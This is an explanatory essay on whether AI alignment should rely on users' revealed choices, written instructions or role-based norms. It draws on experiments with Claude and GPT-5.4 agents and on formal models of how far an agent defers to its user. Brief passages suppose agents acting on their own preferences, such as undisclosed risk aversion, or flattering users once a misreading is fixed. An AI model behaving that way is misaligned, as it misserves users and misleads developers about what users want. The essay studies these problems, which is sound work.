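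Carroll and colleagues make this argument with Diana and Bob. When tired, Diana rates being left alone 10 and a nudge −100. When energised, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100. Bob's numbers are the same, and the AI's actions change his state in the same way. Any rule that uses only this information must therefore treat the two alike, so it can't be right for both if we think the system should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone.

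Companies could not solve this problem by collecting more data of the same kind. The example already includes how each person would judge every action in both states, including what the energised Diana thinks about nudging the tired Diana, so further choices would add no new information.

One could object that the two cases look identical only because the model leaves out their differences. For example, conspiracy theories are mostly false, while exercise tends to make people feel better. Carroll and colleagues accept that the result depends partly on such omissions, but doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant in practice. The missing facts also aren't facts about what people choose. To decide whether the user who came to prefer T was learning, we would check whether the nine faults in the letter were real.

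Checking facts is less useful when AI mainly changes people's tastes. Wanting a warm AI companion isn't an error the way believing in a non-existent plot is. Kirk and colleagues measured participants' health instead, which is reasonable, but someone could enjoy an AI companion for reasons a loneliness questionnaire doesn't cover.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should govern how AI changes people's preferences rather than try to satisfy fixed ones. They want those changes to be well grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. The last condition is hard to apply to Bob, because he endorses his conversion afterwards but would have rejected it beforehand. Requiring endorsement both before and after a change would protect him, but it would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana.

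Kanwal and Tran also point out that measuring preferences can change them. People tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference before. So a user who votes for F without caring much either way may like F a little more by the next vote, even if the company hasn't yet trained anything on the first one.

A person could try to settle the matter in advance by saying which changes to their preferences they would accept. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Both instructions are explicit, but the assistant still has to decide which one to follow.

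## Choices against written instructions for AI agents that act for a user, 2024 to 2026

If choices can mislead, a company could ask users what they want instead. Asking matters more when people hand tasks to an AI agent, because the agent needs the user's preferences before it acts, and the user may never see the options it rejected. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent might buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

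### Thirteen choices or a paragraph

Ellis and Huang tested whether people tell an agent more through their past choices or through written instructions. They analysed results from 267 American adults, who each chose between two lotteries 13 times. The participants then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their earlier choices while writing. Finally, they made 13 new choices without knowing that the researchers would use them to score the agents. The agents' picks could determine a participant's bonus, so everyone had a reason to write good instructions.

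The agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that received different information about each person.

| What the agent had to go on | Share of new choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices between easy lotteries | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

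The difference between choices and instructions was small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the instructions. In the easy questions, one lottery was clearly better or paid much more on average, so most people chose the same way and their choices revealed little about them.

Claude's descriptions did about as well as the choices themselves, so people's own instructions seem to have done worse because people found them hard to write. Claude's descriptions were also much longer, averaging about 1,550 characters against 240 for people's instructions. An agent could therefore draft a description from someone's choices and let them correct it. But the quality of the draft matters, since accuracy was 71% when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions and made the predictions.

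Choices predicted better than instructions for 46% of participants, instructions predicted better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had the biggest advantage for people who departed most from expected utility theory, which holds that people choose the lottery with the highest average utility. For example, someone might take \$30 for certain over an 80% chance of \$40, but take a 20% chance of \$40 over a 25% chance of \$30. The second pair divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so the theory requires choosing the same prize in both. Each participant had four opportunities for a reversal of this general kind, and three quarters made at least one. Each reversal lowered the accuracy of predictions from instructions by about 4 percentage points, and from choices by about 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more to explain, since they would have to describe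 how they treat probabilities as well as how much they value money.

Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them in one set of lotteries. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that predicted them better, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most picked the agent they believed was at least as good, but their beliefs were often wrong. Letting users decide whether an agent should follow their choices or their instructions therefore won't reliably give them the more accurate agent.

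### Predicting a choice and serving a want

Ellis and Huang count a prediction as correct if the person went on to make that choice. This is a sensible measure for small lotteries, where people have little reason to fool themselves or impress anyone. It is less suitable for the user with the job application letter. Suppose this user has picked the flattering answer on 13 tired evenings, but writes: "List every fault, even if I seem to want praise." If they pick the flattering answer again tonight, the measure scores an agent that copies their choices as correct and one that follows the instruction as wrong. Yet the user may have written the instruction to stop the agent from copying those choices.

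Even among lotteries, an accurate agent has to reproduce reversals like the one with \$30 and \$40. Some people would defend that pair of choices after hearing the argument against it, and the agent is right to reproduce both choices for them. Others would want to change one of the choices, so the agent would be repeating their mistake.

Researchers could instead show people both agents' picks, explain any inconsistencies, and ask which set they would rather have. That would be closer to measuring what people want, although their answer would be another choice, made with the options presented in a particular way. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when temptation or a wish to look good makes their choices differ from their statements.

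### When the agent's preferences enter the record

An agent that knows nothing about the user still has to choose, so its choices reflect its own leanings. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites work by Buchanan and Foster, who found that every model they tested avoided risk in economic decisions, but to very different degrees. Given identical instructions, one agent may therefore invest a user's money more cautiously than another. If a company later treats those investments as the user's revealed preferences, it will attribute the agent's caution to the user.

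Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, asks when an analyst can separate the two. In this model, an agent follows the user's preferences with probability α and its own otherwise. Each set of preferences works through the logit choice rule, so the probability that the agent picks option x from menu A is

a(x, A) = α · u(x)/Σu(y) + (1 − α) · v(x)/Σv(y),

where the sums run over every option y on the menu. Here u(x) is the strength of x for the user, v(x) is its strength for the agent, and both are above zero. Suleymanov calls α the agent's compliance, and the similarity of u and v its alignment.

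Suppose the user's strengths are 3 for the thorough answer (T), 2 for the short answer (S) and 1 for F. The agent's own strengths are 1 for T, 2 for S and 3 for F, and it follows the user half the time.

| Menu | User's own choices | Agent acting for itself | Agent acting for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| {S, F, T} | T 1/2, S 1/3, F 1/6 | T 1/6, S 1/3, F 1/2 | 1/3 each |
| {S, T} | T 3/5, S 2/5 | T 1/3, S 2/3 | T 7/15, S 8/15 |

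The agent picks T and S equally often when F is available, but picks S slightly more often than T when F isn't. This violates Luce's independence axiom, although choices based on either the user's preferences or the agent's alone would satisfy it. With F available, the agent picks it half the time when following its own preferences, but only a sixth of the time when following the user's. Its picks of T and S in that case therefore come mostly from the user's preferences, which favour T.

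Suleymanov proves that the agent's picks violate the axiom exactly when α is strictly between 0 and 1 and the user's and agent's strengths are not proportional. Within the model, a violation therefore shows that the agent has preferences that differ from the user's and sometimes acts on them.

### With and without the user's own choices

If the analyst also knows how often the user would choose each option, written h(x, A), the violation reveals the value of α. For two options x and y that appear on both menus A and B, let

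Δ = a(x, A)·a(y, B) − a(y, A)·a(x, B),

Φ = a(x, A)·h(y, B) + h(x, A)·a(y, B) − a(y, A)·h(x, B) − h(y, A)·a(x, B).

Then α = Δ/Φ, where Δ measures how much the agent's odds between x and y change from one menu to the other, and Φ makes the same comparison across the agent's picks and the user's. With T as x, S as y, and the two menus in the table, Δ is 1/45 and Φ is 2/45, so α is ½. The analyst can then subtract the user's half of the picks and recover the agent's own strengths. Comparing T with F wouldn't work in this example, because the agent picks them equally often whether or not S is on the menu.

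If the agent's picks match the user's choices exactly, the analyst can't tell whether the agent shares the user's preferences or merely defers to the user. Either kind of agent serves the user equally well today, but if an update made the agent defer less often, it might start choosing things the user dislikes, unless it shared the user's preferences.

Usually nobody records what the user would have chosen, because the user delegated the choice to avoid making it. Suleymanov shows that an analyst can still identify both the user's and the agent's strengths from the agent's picks alone if there are at least four options and the picks violate the independence axiom, except in rare numerical coincidences. The method solves a cubic equation for each option, and the solutions include the user's strength, the agent's strength and usually a false one. The analyst can discard the false solutions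 because they imply different values of α for different options.

But the analyst can't tell which strengths belong to whom. In one of Suleymanov's examples, the method finds strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 5 for four options, with a weight of ¾, and strengths of 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, with a weight of ¼. The two sets rank the options in opposite orders. The agent could be following the user three quarters of the time or only one quarter, and both explanations would fit its choices equally well. The analyst can tell from the record how far apart the two sets of preferences are, but needs outside evidence, such as a few choices the user made personally, to tell which set is the user's.

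Other things could produce the same pattern. The choices of a user who is in a hurry on some evenings and needs detail on others also follow a mixture of two logit rules, so an agent that copied this user perfectly would appear to have preferences of its own. If the user's choices were on record, an analyst could see that they violate the axiom too. Near-duplicate options also cause violations, as in the example of the red and blue buses. Every calculation here needs menus of at least three options, so α can't be identified from records that contain only pairs, like those of Ellis and Huang.

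In this model, alignment also means agreeing with the preferences behind the user's choices, including any mistakes. An agent perfectly aligned with the person who picks the boil-wash guide will order a boil wash. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) addresses the corresponding problem in agents by combining a model's stated beliefs with a utility function estimated from its choices, which helps separate factual errors from misaligned preferences. If an agent recommends boiling wool because of a false belief that boiling is safe, the developer should correct that belief.

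### Agents that misread the menu

An agent can also fail by misunderstanding which options it may choose from, like the one that looked for an economics paper in a political science journal. Kops and Tsakas suppose that the agent picks the best option from its own interpretation of the menu, which may leave out real options or include ones that aren't on the real menu. They assume only that adding options to the real menu never removes any from the agent's interpretation.

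Under this assumption, the agent's picks still reveal some of its preferences. If it takes S from one menu and T from a larger menu that contains the first, it must have considered S both times, so it prefers T to S. Kops and Tsakas prove that a single ranking and some pattern of misreading can explain the picks if and only if the preferences inferred this way never form a cycle.

An agent may make the same picks as the user but rank the answers differently. Suppose the user ranks three answers, with T first, then S (a short answer), then F (a flattering one). The agent picks T whenever it is available and S from {S, F}, just as the user would. But when the user asks for F alone, the agent gives S. One explanation is that the agent does not recognize F as an option and treats a request for praise as a request for a short answer. In that case, its picks show that it prefers T to S, but F could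 be anywhere in its ranking, even first. If a later update fixed the misreading, the agent might start flattering the user at every opportunity.

An odd response to a menu with one option warns that the agent may be misreading menus. If an agent picks F when F is the only option, it has noticed F, and by assumption it also notices F on every larger menu. If it passes this test for every option and always picks something that is on the menu, it reads all menus correctly, and it then has a consistent ranking exactly when its choices satisfy WARP. Giving an agent one-option menus therefore helps a developer check whether it reads menus correctly.

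### The case against preferences as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system shouldn't treat satisfying the user's preferences as its goal, even if an analyst could recover them perfectly.

They first point out that a preference doesn't include the reasons for it. Someone may choose T over S because they want the job, because they enjoy criticism, or because they think a long answer shows respect. Their reason affects how they would judge an answer nobody has compared before. People form preferences by weighing such reasons, so a system that learns only the preferences may extend them in ways those people would reject.

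People also can't always weigh their reasons against each other. In one example, someone has to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. The person may be unable to compare the two, but a reward function has to score one higher or score them equally.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because people are usually willing to trade price against quality or time against comfort. They object to extending it to an assistant that helps someone with their whole life for years, when the person's preferences will change and some may involve harming others.

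Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. They found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79% never defined or described what they meant by values. Pairs of readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. The heavy reliance on preferences isn't surprising, because the researchers searched for papers that cited four influential studies, mostly about learning from human feedback. The figures therefore describe one well-known line of research better than the whole field, but that line includes the methods behind most chatbots.

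### Norms for a role and richer models of value

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards that suit its role. The people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. For a general assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't claim to be certain of what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, respects their values and refuses to harm others. The assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, but it treats them as information about how to help. With the application letter, it might notice that the user likes praise and point out the nine faults kindly.

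They argue that companies already do something like this when they ask raters which of two answers is more helpful or truthful. The rater judges the answers by that standard and may personally prefer the one they didn't pick.

Written standards can also be ambiguous. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A rule such as "be helpful" could justify giving the answers, refusing, or explaining only the ideas. The paper proposes "thick" models of value, which specify what counts as a value and how values relate to each other, but not which values people should hold.

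One thick model defines values as criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely a means to something else. In an interview with a language model, participants consider how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. The method asks participants what they would pay attention to when deciding how to respond, rather than recording slogans such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice". Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few working examples.

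### What evidence would identify a norm or a value

To use any of these proposals, a developer has to find out which norms or values people actually hold, and much of the evidence is the choices people make.

One norm is that a good assistant tells people about the faults in their work. A developer could show a panel two answers about a letter, F and T, and ask which one a good assistant would give. The panel would be choosing from a menu of two, and its votes could form cycles, favour the first answer listed, or depend on mistaken beliefs about the letter. Asking about a standard changes what the votes mean, and praise probably influences the panel members less because they didn't write the letter. But the developer would still need a theory of how people's votes relate to what they think.

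A developer could instead look at what people do. To learn that dinner guests shouldn't take the last apple, the developer could watch whether guests leave it and how others react when someone takes it. Both are observations of people's choices, but the second goes beyond the preferences of the guest deciding whether to take the apple.

Values raise the same difficulty. Edelman and colleagues say that to find out whether someone values integrity, we need to ask about particular trade-offs, such as whether to tell the truth or be kind, or whether to keep a promise under pressure. They are right that we need some idea of what integrity is before we know which questions to ask, but the answers are still choices between options, even if hypothetical ones. If someone claimed to value integrity but chose the convenient lie every time, we would doubt that they held the value, or at least that it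 mattered much to them.

The reasons people give for their choices are further evidence, but they are unreliable too. In Wu's experiment, people readily explained why they had preferred an answer they had rejected. An interview about values could also give people ideas they didn't have before, especially if a persuasive language model conducts it.

These proposals therefore mostly change how choices are used rather than replace them. When a reward model is trained on one user's votes, a vote for F counts as a reason to give F. Under a role-based norm, the developer can treat the same vote as evidence that the user is discouraged, and still tell them about the faults. The norm allows this because it includes a judgement that the votes don't supply. A company that makes this judgement badly can override its users while claiming to serve their deeper values.

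### What choices have in their favour

A user's choices provide a check on a developer's claims about what the user values, and that check doesn't depend on the developer's opinion of how the user ought to live. This is one of the best reasons to keep using revealed preferences. A user who keeps rejecting long critiques may have good reasons that the developer hasn't considered, such as a deadline in ten minutes.

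Choices also take little effort to collect. Participants in Ellis and Huang's experiment had to spend at least a minute on their instructions, while two well-chosen questions gave the agent as much information. An agent that buys groceries can learn from purchases the user has already made, and few people would want to describe their grocery preferences at length.

Stated preferences have biases too. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that they tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially acceptable answers, while choices reflect the trade-offs people face. For example, someone may tell a shopping agent to buy only ethically produced clothes because they would like to be that kind of person, then return everything that costs more than \$50. The returns don't prove that the ethical concern was insincere, but an agent that ignored them would waste the user's money and time.

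An agent that has both a user's choices and their written instructions has to decide what to do when the two conflict. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the agent given the choices and the agent given the instructions made different predictions in about a quarter of cases. When given both sources, Claude sided with the instructions in 67% of these conflicts, and GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own. Ellis and Huang think this difference may reflect how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models.
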